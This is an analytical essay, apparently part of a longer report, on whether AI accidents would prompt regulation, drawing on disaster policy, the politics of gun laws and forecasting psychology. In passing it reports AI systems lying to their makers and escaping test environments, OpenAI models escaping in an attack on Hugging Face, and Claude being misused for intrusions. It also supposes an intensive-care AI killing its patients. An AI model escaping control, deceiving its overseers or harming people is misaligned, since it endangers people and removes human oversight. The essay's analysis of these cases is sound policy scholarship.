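Yudkowsky's 2017 essay explains why such disagreement can stop people from acting even when many of them are privately worried. It describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People did not want to look foolish, so they tried to appear calm while they watched the others, who also looked calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard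 it, which makes it socially safe to leave. Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI will come with no such alarm, only signs like the smoke, which are "always going to be arguable".

The essay is about signs that human-level AI is near, so it applies to accidents only by analogy. An accident on every front page may work somewhat more like an alarm, because each reader knows that the others have seen it. But they still have to agree on the cause. *AI fire alarm scenarios*, which lists possible alarms and tries to estimate their probabilities, gives the example of AI financial assistants that put their clients' money into Ponzi schemes. The author expects little alarm, because people would struggle to tell whether the assistants were incompetent or misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend.

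False alarms may make agreement even harder. *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person always raises an AI danger too early and others rightly dismiss the warning, which makes the subject hard to raise again once the technology has advanced enough to justify concern. Research on focusing events suggests the opposite, that policy windows tend to open as experience of the same problem accumulates. Both could be true if people see a pattern in repeated injuries but stop listening after repeated false alarms.

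Elmore compares hoping for a warning shot to waiting for the cavalry, and describes how a real AI disaster could go unrecognised. In Elmore's scenario, an AI system running the machines in intensive care units decides that its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and those still following the story may end up arguing about end-of-life care. Elmore concludes that people recognise a warning only if it fits a picture of the danger they already have.

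The scenario is plausible, but it depends on the deaths being scattered and the cause being hard to find. An AI accident clearly caused by one product, as in the elixir case, would leave less room for competing explanations.

The 2026 essay *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* treats the need for a warning shot as human nature but doubts that people would still recognize one. Political groups now get their news from separate feeds, so an event that might once have united a country can be reframed or dismissed before people take it in. AI also improves so steadily that a casual reader notices no single leap, much as a spectator beside a racetrack cannot tell a car going 150 miles an hour from one going 400. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 confirmed a fear that most Americans shared, but people who worry about AI have different fears, so an incident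 might confirm one group's and leave the others still waiting for the event they fear.

The essay does not measure whether any of this has made governments less responsive. National agreement may also matter less than the essay assumes, since the 1938 drug law passed with little attention from the general public. A divided public is a bigger obstacle when a rule would burden voters themselves or when the parties have already taken opposite sides.

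### Clear incidents may come too late

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. Any warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker system, and weaker systems may never give a clear one. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence, they write, does not destroy a tenth of the planet. People used to say that the world would take notice if an AI system ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. By 2025 systems had done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares saw little reaction.

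*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that people could pass a point of no return without realising it. The author asked a researcher what would change their mind, and the researcher said an AI system taking control of a data centre. The author thinks that would probably be too late.

The strongest version of this claim, that no public incident will happen while people can still respond, has been hard to defend since the attack on Hugging Face. *Preparing for a warning shot* had already doubted it. A milder version, that only ambiguous incidents will happen that early, is still defensible but difficult to test, because anyone can call an incident ambiguous after it happens.

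### Acting on the wrong thing

Even a forceful response may fail to address the danger. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an AI-assisted pandemic could increase the demand for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if a terrorist had tricked an AI system into helping, companies could say that the system had been too stupid to notice and that the remedy was a more intelligent one. People clearly understood Sputnik as a warning, and the United States responded by speeding up its own research.

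Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, much of the industry was arguing about open models, which anyone can download and run. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open models. The argument was partly relevant, because observers put these models only three to six months behind the leading models and users can sometimes strip out their safeguards. But a ban would not have stopped OpenAI's own models from escaping.

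A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that nuclear protesters mainly opposed weapons, but governments imposed the strict regulation on civilian power. By analogy, an AI accident might lead governments to stop the public from buying advanced chips while the large laboratories carried on.

Some replies to Soares suggest that an imprecise response could still help. One reader noted that governments already know how to impose sanctions and break up companies, so they might use those tools on AI without understanding it well. Another pointed out that only a few countries control the critical steps in making advanced chips, so their governments could affect AI development everywhere. But a third warned that breaking up large companies would intensify the race between the resulting firms.

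Campaigners can even benefit when the response to an event is only loosely connected to it. American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if enough people in government already wanted a ban.

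## The case that the outcome depends on conditions and preparation

The third view is that an accident leads to new rules only where certain things are already in place, such as a drafted proposal, an agency able to carry it out, and allies in office. For example, if a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence only because enough officials already wanted one, those officials would matter as much as the disaster. This view would explain why optimists and sceptics can both find cases that support their position.

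### Five conditions for a treaty

International agreements are the hardest test, because no government can impose one alone. On this view, an event is most likely to lead to an agreement when five things are true at the time:

1. An institution already exists with technical experts and enough standing among rival governments to bring them together and draft a text.
2. The evidence of what caused the harm is clear.
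3. The harm crosses borders, so several countries have a direct stake.
4. The main powers' political incentives favour cooperation.
5. Somebody has a workable solution ready.

The list comes from comparing the responses to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19. For example, Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders and led to two binding conventions within five months, while Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty.

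Preparation is easiest to trace in the ozone case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Chemical companies lobbied against regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. By 1985 the United Nations Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had been a leading opponent of regulation, but it became a supporter because it had developed substitutes that it could sell at a profit. Even the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, backed a strong treaty after Secretary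 of State George Shultz accepted the science.

Political scientists use the term policy entrepreneur for someone who pushes a ready proposal through a policy window. Senator Kefauver was one in 1962. In the ozone negotiations, Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, brokered the compromises. So much was already prepared that it is hard to tell how much the discovery of the ozone hole contributed to the treaty. A treaty might have followed a few years later without the discovery.

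Advanced AI meets few of the five conditions. No international body combines technical knowledge of AI with the diplomatic standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986. If AI agents disrupted financial markets, investigators could argue for months about whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or an attacker. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a policy window without any accident, and several governments set up AI safety institutes. But Britain's international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration. Congress passed the 1938 drug law without having to persuade any other country, so the missing conditions are a much stronger reason to doubt that there will be an AI treaty than to doubt that there will be an American or European law.

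### Further conditions for AI incidents

The eight-part test for AI warning shots requires an event to be visceral, but an event's technical seriousness does little to make it visceral. In 2015 hackers cut off the electricity of about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline company but never touched the controls of its fuel pipeline. The company still stopped pumping, drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

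Blame could be especially hard to establish after a pandemic. A virus designed with AI might carry no trace that AI was used. The company that ran the model could search its records if it had kept them, but it might not be willing to reveal what it found. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts, or use a model that no company monitors.

Of these conditions, campaigners can do most about having a response ready. Even then, they may have to wait while governments try easier measures first. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, the easiest measure is better defence. When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had misused its model Claude, it argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial to defenders. Governments would then focus on resilience, the ability to withstand harm, rather than on preventing the development of dangerous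 systems. People who mainly fear cyberattacks could reasonably call that a success, but it would be a failure for those who fear superintelligence. Having a bill ready would not help them much if legislators preferred resilience because it cost AI companies nothing.

### Who says that it matters

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* adds a condition that neither list includes, which is that the AI companies themselves stress that the incident matters. Its author suspects this is partly why the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face made an impression. Similar incidents had gone almost unnoticed. Anthropic had disclosed in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment, but the disclosure was buried in a 244-page document. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions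 of records, but the details came from little-known security firms.

The essay itself describes a counterexample. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful intrusions. The news reached front pages, but within a month the urgency had gone, and Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. A company's word was not enough that time. One difference is that Anthropic was reporting on foreign criminals, while OpenAI was admitting that it had lost control of its own models, and people may believe a warning more readily when it embarrasses the speaker. Another, which the essay acknowledges, is that OpenAI's incident was more serious because its model had exploited a previously unknown software flaw. The claim about authority is a plausible explanation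 of why people paid attention, but nobody has tested it.

### Counts across many events

Better evidence comes from researchers who first list the events and then look for policies that followed. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) does this for US state legislation between 1989 and 2014, comparing states in the year after a mass shooting with other states and other years. A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced in the state by about 15 per cent. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. The laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures did not change significantly, and laws that tightened restrictions did not increase significantly overall.

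These results suggest that a shocking event does not always push policy in one direction. The shootings prompted proposals from both sides, and the party in power passed the kind it already favoured. If legislators already see AI as a source of national strength, an AI incident could similarly lead them to pass laws that support the industry. The lack of a detected effect in Democratic states is weaker evidence, because legislatures pass only a small share of the bills they consider, so a modest increase would be hard to detect.

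Local policy responses to natural disasters also depend on conditions. Rosbach's *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy* describes a study by Leanne Giordono and colleagues of 15 extreme weather events in the United States between March 2012 and June 2017, including floods, tornadoes, wildfires and a landslide. The researchers scored each community on several conditions and looked for combinations shared by communities that adopted new policies. Every such combination included a high-impact event, meaning one with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration. Focused media coverage was also necessary in Democratic-leaning communities, while the additional condition in Republican-leaning ones was recent experience of other unusual weather.

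The policies were modest, such as levees, fire breaks and community tornado shelters. The researchers found no community that responded by cutting emissions. Giordono summarised the reasoning as "We don't want anyone else to die from tornadoes, so we build a shelter." AI campaigners worry about this preference for resilience over prevention, although it is reasonable for a town, whose own emissions barely affect the climate. The researchers chose events without first checking whether policy had changed, so their sample was not biased towards events that led to famous laws. But 15 cases are too few to test all the ways that several conditions can combine.

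In *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024) identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020. They count three (23 per cent), in 1868, 1987 and 2005, that contributed to a fundamental change in flood policy, such as the 1991 decision to put land-use planning ahead of engineering works. The number of deaths did not predict which floods would change policy. A flood in 1910 killed 27 people and led only to minor revisions of the law, while the 1987 flood killed eight. Attention did not predict policy change either, because newspapers and parliament took no particular notice of the 1987 flood.

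Glaus and colleagues conclude that heavy damage is necessary but not sufficient for policy change, and that influential groups must already favour change. Their figures support the claim about damage better than the claim about groups. The three floods that changed policy each cost more than 1.2 billion Swiss francs in adjusted terms, while none of the other ten reached 1 billion. Damage alone therefore distinguishes the floods that changed policy from those that didn't. To show that damage is not sufficient, the researchers would need an equally expensive flood that did not change policy.

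The Swiss record also shows how a base rate can mislead. The 1876 flood struck half the cantons and cost more than 800 million francs, but politicians reacted cautiously because legislation around that time already met the demand for flood protection. An accident may lead to no new rule because people have already responded to an earlier accident.

Comparisons between countries mostly find that disasters have weak political effects. *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?*, an MIT Press Reader interview about research on 58 countries, reports that strongly democratic countries were more likely to raise their climate ambitions after extreme weather, but the effect appeared to be short-lived. *Defocusing disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) cites research on 85 countries that found no general link between exposure to natural hazards and better policies for reducing disaster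 risk. It also cites a study of European political parties in which only the Greens paid more attention to the environment after severe weather, and only briefly.

### Why alarm may not become policy

Galanis and colleagues offer an explanation for these weak effects in a mathematical model published by the London School of Economics. In the model, a government that wants to be re-elected divides its money between rebuilding and mitigation (cutting the emissions that cause climate change). A disaster affects mitigation in two opposite ways. Through the signal channel, voters who have just lived through a storm overestimate the risk of another and want more mitigation. Through the output channel, the storm destroys wealth and creates repair bills, so money for mitigation is harder to spare.

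In the simplest version, a disaster increases mitigation if

βακθψ > γδK₀

and reduces it if the inequality runs the other way. On the left, β is the weight that voters and politicians give to the future, α is how well mitigation reduces climate risk, and κ is how much that risk raises the chance of another disaster. θ measures how far people overreact to a vivid event, and ψ how much one disaster raises future risk. On the right, γ measures how much more painful spending becomes when money is short, K₀ is the country's capital, and δ is the share of it lost in the disaster.

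Rearranging gives a threshold for severity:

δ* = βακθψ / (γK₀).

Suppose, for illustration, that the top line equals 0.06 and the bottom line 0.3. A disaster that destroys less than 20 per cent of the country's capital then leads to more mitigation, and a worse one leads to less. If people gave the future twice as much weight, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. The most alarming disasters could therefore be the least likely to produce preventive policy. In a longer version of the model, the shortfall can last a decade because wealth takes longer to rebuild than fear takes to fade. The researchers add that even when money is available, officials managing a crisis may have little time to draft long-term legislation.

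This conclusion depends partly on a simplification in the short formula. Severity appears only on the right-hand side, so a worse disaster does more damage but does not frighten people more. If fear grew as fast as damage, there would be no such threshold.

Galanis and colleagues illustrate the model with the storms that struck Western Europe in early 1990. They compare Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which had far more weather disasters than usual that year, with 12 other countries. Between 1990 and 2000, the four had on average 0.303 fewer mitigation laws than the comparison group. Public concern had risen most in the countries with the greatest damage. In Luxembourg, where the storms cost 3 per cent of GDP, the share of people seriously concerned about global warming rose by 30 per cent between 1989 and 1991, yet it was the only country in their comparison where lawmaking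 did not increase.

The authors call this an illustration, not a definitive test, and it may be weak even as an illustration. A gap of 0.303 laws per country is about one law across all four. The grouping is also odd. Finland counts as severely hit because it had two disasters in a year when it would normally have had almost none. Belgium had six, as many as the Netherlands, but is in the comparison group because it has more in a typical year. The four countries' extra damage came to about 0.12 per cent of GDP a year, which seems too little to delay legislation for most of a decade, especially as many climate laws cost governments little to pass.

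The general idea is still useful for thinking about AI. An AI system that escapes from a test destroys very little, so governments would have money and time to respond. A pandemic started with AI's help would be far more frightening, but it might keep officials busy with hospitals and vaccines for years. Galanis and colleagues recommend setting money aside before a disaster, so that rebuilding does not use up the funds for prevention, and making commitments that outlast one term of office.

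### Explaining everything afterwards

A long enough list of conditions can explain any outcome once the outcome is known. A defender of the view can point to a missing condition if an accident leads to nothing, or say that the missing conditions did not matter if it leads to a law. The list of conditions for a treaty rests on four main cases, but five conditions, each met or unmet, can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so many other lists would have fitted those cases equally well. Some conditions are also hard to judge in advance. In 1984 hardly anyone would have judged the Reagan administration ready for a strong environmental treaty.

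Defenders could answer this objection by making predictions. Before any accident, they would have to score each condition, name the rule they expected and the date by which it should pass, and estimate the probability that it would pass by then. Those probabilities would have to be more accurate than the base rate. Suppose that 13 future floods follow the Swiss pattern and three of them change policy. A forecaster who gives every flood a 23 per cent chance of changing policy will have an average squared error of 0.18. One who uses the conditions to pick out the right three, giving them 60 per cent and the rest 10 per cent, will have an error of 0.04. If the 60 per cent goes to three floods that change nothing, the error will be 0.28, which is worse than ignoring the conditions and using the base rate.

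In an email to UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin expected that whenever guns returned to the news, better-organised supporters of gun control would have specific policies ready, which earlier campaigners did not. Poliquin was predicting preparation, not that more laws would pass. Opponents prepare as well, and the Review's article reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

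A comparable forecast for AI might be that, within two years of the next serious incident, US states that already had a drafted bill and a committed sponsor will be at least twice as likely to adopt a binding rule as states that had neither. A correct forecast would not prove that preparation works, because campaigners tend to draft bills where they expect to win. A funder could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of several similar states receive help with drafting.

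### Where the three positions part

The three views give different answers to three questions about any incident.

| Question | Incidents bring lasting rules | Incidents change little | The outcome depends on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people foresee the reaction? | Broadly yes, because visible victims create pressure to act | Broadly yes, because people will disagree and governments will stall | Only if they know who is prepared and who holds power |
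| How fast does it fade? | Slowly enough for a vote | Before anything useful passes | The speed matters less if a proposal is ready |
| Do rules pass and survive? | Often, and inertia then protects them | Seldom, or they address the wrong danger | Where a coalition wanted them beforehand and goes on defending them |

If nobody can foresee which incidents will alarm people, campaigners have to prepare for many kinds at once. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, that it is hard to predict whether major warning shots are coming, but they argue that society is not ready to make full use of them. Elmore's point that people recognise only the dangers they already have a picture of fits the view that preparation matters, since campaigners can try to supply the picture in advance.

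The fading of public alarm matters more when legislation takes longer. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, which uses data from 2010 to 2014, found that exposure to a wildfire increased support for climate action, but that the effect had disappeared a year later. Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no significant effect. Alarm that lasted a year would have outlasted the eight months between the elixir deaths and the 1938 drug law, but not the four years between the Swiss floods of 1987 and the act that followed.

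The counts of gun laws and local weather policies show what governments adopted, but not whether it was still in force five years later.

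## Can people foresee how the public will react?

Anyone who plans around a future AI accident relies on a forecast of how people will react to it. Such forecasts are common in public debate. In 2020, some British officials expected "behavioural fatigue" among people under restrictions, and commentators expected a backlash against driverless cars. The people who make these forecasts seldom give a number that anyone could check later. Psychologists have collected checkable predictions of reactions to smaller events, such as breakups, elections and football games, and the errors follow a pattern.

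### Predicting one's own feelings

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, compared how happy people expected to be after an event with how happy people actually were after it. In their first study, 571 psychology students at the University of Texas rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted an average rating of 3.89 for two months after one. Students whose relationships had ended within the previous two months gave an average of 5.42. Subtracting the actual rating from the predicted one gives

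3.89 − 5.42 = −1.53.

The first group expected to be about a point and a half less happy after a breakup than people who had recently been through one actually were. The first group rated their current happiness at 5.27, so a recent breakup seemed to make no measurable difference.

This comparison involves different people, and the students who had avoided breakups may have been the ones a breakup would have upset most. The researchers therefore also followed one group of voters through the 1994 Texas governor's election, in which George W. Bush defeated Ann Richards. Another study asked academics about getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post.

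| Event | Predicted happiness | Actual happiness | Predicted minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup, two months later | 3.89 | 5.42 | −1.53 |
| New relationship, about six months later | 5.79 | 5.91 | −0.12 |
| Refusal of tenure, within five years | 3.42 | 4.71 | −1.29 |
| Award of tenure, within five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | +0.66 |
| Own candidate's defeat, one month later | 4.07 | 5.33 | −1.26 |
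| Own candidate's victory, one month later | 4.90 | 4.40 | +0.50 |

Some of the groups were tiny. Only seven academics had been refused tenure in the previous five years, and the researchers reached just 25 of their 57 voters after the election. But the errors after bad events were all in the same direction, and across the three studies they were much larger and more consistent than the errors after good events. Accidents are bad events, so these are the errors that matter for warning shots.

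Psychologists now call this error the impact bias. Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes. People may picture an event that differs from the one that happens, or hold a mistaken theory about how such events make people feel. They may exaggerate to brace or motivate themselves. They may start from how they would feel at first and adjust too little for the passage of time. They may think about the event and overlook everything else in their lives. Finally, they fail to account for their ability to make the best of things, which the researchers call immune neglect.

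The voters illustrate the last of these causes. Before the election, Richards's supporters rated Bush's promise as a governor 2.93 out of 7 and expected to give the same rating if he won. A month after he won, they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. People who feel stuck with a technology may come to terms with it in the same way. If so, anger at an AI company could fade sooner than its critics expect, even if the company has fixed nothing.

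Exaggerating to motivate people is a particular problem in politics. A campaigner who says the public will never forgive the next accident may be trying to produce that reaction. Schubert's distinction between predictions and warnings applies here too.

Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, studied people's tendency to think about one event and forget everything else. Two months before a football game, they asked 27 fans at the University of Virginia how happy they would be after it. The team won. Fans who had only made a prediction expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, on a nine-point scale, but were 0.14 points below it, an error of 1.57. Other fans first estimated how much time they would spend on ordinary activities, such as classes and meals, on a day soon after the game. They expected to be 0.08 points above their usual happiness but were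 0.54 points below it, an error of 0.62. With so few fans, the difference between the two groups' errors was statistically marginal, though the exercise also moderated people's predictions in larger studies.

In one of those studies, 73 students imagined that the space shuttle *Columbia* had collided with the Russian space station Mir, killing everyone on both. Students who had first thought about their everyday activities expected to be less unhappy, and to think less about the accident, than students who had not. Nobody could compare these predictions with actual reactions, because the accident was imaginary. But Wilson and colleagues also asked football fans, on the Monday or Tuesday after real games, what they had been thinking about that day. Only three of the 283 thoughts the fans listed were about the game.

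A forecaster could adapt this exercise to AI. Before predicting how Americans will feel a month after an accident, they could list what else will be happening that month, such as an election campaign, a war or a rise in petrol prices. The list would probably make the prediction more moderate, and perhaps more accurate.

People also expect to feel worse about larger death tolls, but they may be wrong. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* (2015) describes an experiment that the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James published in 2008. Some participants read a short summary of a newspaper article about a disaster that killed either five or 10,000 people, and predicted how sad the full article would make them. Those who read about 10,000 deaths predicted more sadness. Other participants read the full article and reported being equally sad at either death toll. In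 a second experiment, people who read that 500 had died were no sadder than people who read that 15 had died, unless they also saw photographs of the dead.

One weakness of the first experiment is that the forecasters read a summary while the others read a whole article, whose details may have distracted them from the number of deaths. Equal sadness also doesn't imply equal support for a new law, since a voter can decide that 10,000 deaths warrant more action without feeling sadder about them. Still, the result counts against the assumption that an accident twice as deadly will alarm the public twice as much. It is consistent with the record of Swiss floods, where the number of deaths did not predict which floods changed policy. The results with photographs support the argument that legislators find it harder to resist a bill when its opponents must face identifiable victims.

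### An objection about wording

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that psychologists' own methods had produced part of the impact bias. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Because they have just imagined the event, people may think the question is about their feelings towards it. Later the researchers ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the event, so the two answers may concern different things.

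Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, students predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won. One to three days after he won, some of them rated their happiness in general and others rated their happiness about the result. John McCain's supporters had predicted they would be very unhappy. Their predictions were too low by 1.44 standard deviations, a very large error, when compared with ratings of general happiness, but were off by only 0.05 when compared with ratings of happiness about the result. Across supporters of both candidates, predicted and actual happiness correlated at 0.30 for the general question and 0.89 for the specific one.

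In a follow-up study, the researchers asked 99 students the general question and then asked how they had understood it. Depending on the wording of the options, 75 or 81 per cent said they had thought it was about the election.

Wilson and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2000. In a study of the 1996 presidential election, they reminded people of the election before asking how they felt, and still found the bias. In another study, people who failed to get a job were less unhappy ten minutes later than they had predicted, though they could hardly have forgotten the failure so soon. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that the Levine group's survey of earlier research left out contrary studies, misclassified or miscoded others, and merged experimental conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. Levine's group answered in *Like Schrödinger's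 Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern remained the same after the exclusions and recoding that their critics recommended.

The two sides disagree less about public reactions than they appear to. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect how they feel in general, even if the usual questions inflate the error. They also say they did not test whether people can predict how long a feeling will last. In one study they describe, people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months later, their daily moods were no worse than before the attacks, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when researchers asked about the attacks.

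Concern and salience differ in the same way in opinion polls. Asking people about an AI accident prompts them to think about it, and they may truthfully say that it frightens them. They may still go through most of their week, and perhaps vote, without considering it. Levine's results suggest that forecasters could predict fairly accurately how concerned people will say they are, but a legislator deciding whether it is safe to ignore the issue needs to know whether people think about it without being asked.

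People may also predict their feelings well once an event has happened. Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, analysed surveys of 202 American adults in 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2011. In each of the first three surveys, people predicted how sad, afraid and angry they would feel about the attacks at roughly the time of the next survey. On a five-point scale, they underestimated their feelings by 0.13 points when predicting one year ahead and overestimated them by 0.16 when predicting seven years ahead. In 2001 they were about equally afraid and angry, but they predicted that by 2002 their anger would exceed their fear by 0.50 points, and the actual gap was 0.52.

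These people were an unusually committed group, about a tenth of the 2,117 who answered the first survey, and the researchers warn that the sample does not represent the American public. They also already knew how the event had made them feel, which most forecasters do not. A survey taken in the week after an AI accident might therefore predict later feelings much better than any survey about a hypothetical one, but it would come too late to help anyone prepare for the accident itself.

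### Social scientists' forecasts

Professional training helps less than one might hope. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two forecasting tournaments during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation and racial bias. They predicted each measure for every month from May 2020 to April 2021. The second tournament began six months later, and its 120 teams had more data.

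The organisers scored the forecasts with a measure called the mean absolute scaled error:

score = average size of the forecast error ÷ average size of past month-to-month changes.

Each team's score was its average error divided by the typical monthly change before the pandemic. For example, if life satisfaction had typically moved by 0.2 points a month and a team's forecasts missed by 0.5 points on average, its score would be 2.5. A score of 1 means the forecasts were as accurate as predicting no change from one month to the next would have been in the pre-pandemic data. The scientists did worse than that on nine of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on eight in the second.

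That standard was harsh, because the past changes came from calmer times. A fairer test compares the scientists with simple statistical models over the same months. The organisers used three: the historical average, a random walk (which projects typical past changes forward from the latest figure) and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three models on only one of the 12 measures. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, mostly of racial bias, but their error on political polarisation was about twice that of the straight-line trend. The scientists were also not significantly more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who made the same forecasts in the first tournament, although they did better on four measures.

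Scientists who had expertise in the subject, worked in interdisciplinary teams, used simpler models and based their predictions on earlier data forecast more accurately. This supports starting any forecast about an AI incident from a base rate, if one exists, and adjusting it only for a good reason.

A second source of evidence suggests that experts tend to expect too much change. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) pooled five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. The scientists were no more accurate than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often less accurate, and they systematically overestimated how well interventions would work. People who think a vivid accident will transform public opinion may make a similar mistake, although an accident that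 kills thousands is far more powerful than anything psychologists try in a laboratory.

During the first months of COVID-19, psychologists often told journalists how the pandemic would change society. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) examined 719 such statements in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*. Many were outside the speaker's field, and the speakers justified them with intuition and analogy. *Behavioral scientists and laypeople misestimate societal effects of COVID-19*, an earlier manuscript from the same project, reports a direct test of such judgments. In spring 2020, 717 behavioural scientists and 394 lay Americans predicted how the pandemic would change aspects of social and psychological life. The two groups were equally inaccurate. Their estimates of the size of the changes were off by more than 20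 per cent, and fewer than half correctly predicted the direction.

When the researchers asked scientists and lay people six months later what had changed, both groups were just as inaccurate about the past. Diep, Hutcherson and Grossmann (2026) found something similar in *Perceived vs. Lived History In Times of Crisis*. They asked 644 Americans to estimate changes during the pandemic, and as a group the respondents got the direction right in five of 13 areas. If people don't know how society reacted to the last crisis, they have little chance of improving their forecasts for the next one, and they may confidently draw lessons from reactions that never happened.

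*The limits of expert judgment* (Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, 2023), written by three of the researchers, says that telling policymakers to ask social scientists how people will react to a pandemic would be "bad advice". That conclusion may go too far. One of the researchers told PsyPost that the scientists were at least more aware of how uncertain such predictions are (*Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change*). None of the 12 measures in the tournaments concerned public demand for regulation after an accident. Somebody who had spent years studying that demand might forecast it better, since expertise in a subject did improve accuracy.

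### Officials and the fear of panic

Officials have often overestimated how strongly the public will react, the opposite mistake to campaigners, who worry that it will not react enough. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists told the British government to expect three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other psychological conditions in the first six months if Germany bombed its cities, according to Richard Titmuss's official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). Germany bombed London and other cities heavily from September 1940, and nothing on that scale occurred. Historians have since argued that the official accounts missed some cases, because people did not report them or doctors treated them as physical illness. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (Edgar Jones and colleagues, 2004) re-examined the evidence and still concluded that civilians had been more resilient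 than the planners predicted.

Sociologists who study disasters have found that panic is rare in fires, floods and explosions. Enrico Quarantelli, who began this research in the early 1950s, used "panic" for flight in which frightened people lose self-control and stop considering others. It happens mainly when people believe they are about to be trapped. Most people look for their relatives, help strangers and try to find out what is going on.

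In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess studied the reactions of officials and other powerful people rather than the public. They distinguished elites who fear panic, elites who cause it and elites who panic themselves, and drew on their research into the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Hurricane Katrina is a well-known example of the harm officials' fears can do. As New Orleans flooded in 2005, there were rumours of widespread violence, many of which later turned out to be false or exaggerated. The mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters instead.

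People who wrongly predict panic also have a hard time discovering their mistake. If an official withholds bad news and the public stays calm, the official can conclude that the secrecy worked, even though people might have been just as calm if they had known.

The same reasoning could weaken an AI warning shot before anyone has a chance to respond. Suppose a company discovers that one of its systems has caused serious harm, tells the government, and persuades officials to keep quiet for six months to avoid alarm. Policymakers would then learn of the event before the public did, so it would no longer meet Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. By the time the news came out, the company could say it had fixed the problem long ago.

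Panic is rare, but public reactions to an AI accident could still do harm. If AI agents emptied thousands of accounts at one bank overnight, its other customers would be acting sensibly if they withdrew their savings the next morning. Sociologists would not call this panic, but the bank could collapse if enough customers did it.

### What AI sceptics say would change their minds

Forecasts of public reactions to AI accidents are hard to score because most depend on an event that has not happened or do not define what would count as a reaction. For example, Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the danger stops being theoretical, but this can be tested only if someone specifies a poll and a deadline.

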